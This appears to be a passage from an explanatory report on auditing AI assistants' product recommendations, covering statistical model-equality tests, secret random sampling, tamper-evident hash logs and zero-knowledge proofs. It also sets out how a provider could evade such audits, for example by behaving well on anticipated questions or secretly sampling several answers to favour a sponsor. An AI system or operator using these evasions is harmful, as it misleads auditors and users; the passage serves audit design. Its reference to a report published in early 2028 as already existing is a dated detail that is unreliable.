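Audits of AI assistants go out of date especially quickly because the assistants are updated often. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that generative AI changes quickly through new models and features. For example, a report published in early 2028 may describe a model that ChatGPT used in spring 2027. The auditor should therefore record the version of the model, the instructions and the search system for every test, and check whether each later change affected the result.

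#### Comparing two sets of outputs

A two-sample test can show whether two systems behave differently. The auditor sends the same requests to the declared model in the testing environment (A) and to the live app (B), and compares the answers. One common statistic, known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S is the average similarity of two independently drawn answers. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they recommend the same laptop and 0 if they don't. If A recommends a Lenovo in 50% of answers and an Asus in the rest, two answers from A agree half the time. If B recommends the Lenovo in 70%, two answers from B agree 58% of the time, and an answer from A agrees with one from B 50% of the time. Then:

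D = 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

Identical systems would have a D of zero, but samples of their answers will differ a little by chance. The auditor therefore pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the systems.

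*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this kind of test to check companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.5%. Of 31 commercial services, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. These differences can have innocent causes, such as compressing a model to save money.

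With 100 laptop requests and ten answers to each, the auditor needs 1,000 answers from the live app, which would take about 20 hours at the Stanford study's pace of 150 queries every three hours. Getting a trustworthy copy of the declared model is harder, since outsiders don't have one. The live app and the copy also have to receive the same search results, or the test will mostly detect changes in the web.

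A significant result shows only that the systems differ, so the auditor still has to find out whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a different model version or something harmless. A test that uses only general questions could miss a change that affects only shopping, so the test requests should match the claim being audited.

#### Audits that a company can anticipate

A company that knows the auditor's questions can behave well on those and do what it likes on the rest. The best defence is to choose requests at random from real use and keep them secret until the test. If advertising affects 1% of requests, the chance that 300 random ones include none of them is:

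0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A sample of 300 requests would therefore very probably include an affected one. To recognise it, the auditor would need to compare the answer with several answers to the same request from a version without advertising, which requires internal access.

*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) studies how well an auditor can estimate a property such as equal treatment of two groups when the company may change its model after seeing the questions. It proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions does better than random sampling. The proof concerns simpler models than ChatGPT, but large language models are very flexible, so the result probably applies to them too. Auditors should therefore put more effort into drawing a random sample and hiding it from the company than into designing ingenious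 questions.

Internal auditors can also examine logged answers from before the company knew about the audit. If OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers after learning of an audit, the logs would still show what users saw earlier, unless OpenAI altered them.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Cryptography can make such changes visible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another file with the same one is practically impossible. OpenAI could publish the fingerprint of its hidden instructions each day without revealing anything useful about their content. It should add a secret random number to each file first, because outsiders could otherwise test guesses at a short instruction. An auditor who received the file a year later could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that it matched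 the published one.

For a log, each new fingerprint can include the previous one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

H is the hash function and recordₜ is the latest entry, such as an answer and everything that went into it. Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, including those the company has already published. Arranging the fingerprints in a tree makes checking faster. An auditor needs only about 30 fingerprints, or roughly one kilobyte, to confirm that one answer is in a log of a billion.

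The fingerprints cost very little compared with running a language model, but storing full inputs for billions of answers would be expensive and create privacy risks. A company could instead keep complete records for a random sample of answers and delete them after the audit.

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody changed a record later, but not that the record was true when the company wrote it or that the company recorded every answer. Users could help check this if ChatGPT gave them a receipt with the fingerprint of each answer. A donor could then hand over a laptop recommendation with its receipt, and an auditor could check that the same answer was in the log.

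### Proofs that a declared model wrote the answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data used in it. OpenAI would first publish a fingerprint of its model. It could then prove that the model with that fingerprint produced a given answer from a particular input, while keeping the model secret.

The computing cost is high. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) in under 15 minutes. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but some large open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. If the time grew in proportion, one proof for a model of that size would take:

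1,000 / 13 × 15 minutes ≈ 19 hours

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and methods have probably improved since 2024, so the real proving time could be much lower. Even at half an hour per answer, proving every ChatGPT answer would be impractical, but a large company could afford the 500 hours of computing needed to prove a random sample of 1,000.

An auditor with internal access can usually do without zero-knowledge proofs. It takes far less computation to rerun the model on the recorded input and compare the answers, allowing for small differences in how servers do the arithmetic. The proofs are more useful when the company wants to convince the public or a competitor without letting anyone see the model.

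The proof also leaves out much of what an auditor of recommendations wants to know. A model that learned to favour advertisers in training would pass, because it is the declared model. An unbiased model that received only reviews praising an advertiser's laptop would also pass, because the proof covers the model's calculation but not how OpenAI chose the pages.

Chance creates another loophole. Suppose the declared model names a sponsor's laptop in 30% of answers. The company could secretly generate three answers and show the user one that names the sponsor whenever there is one. The sponsor would then appear in:

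1 − 0.70³ ≈ 66% of answers

Each of these answers is an output of the declared model, so each would come with a valid proof. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to the random numbers for each answer before generating it, and the proof would have to show that the company used those numbers.
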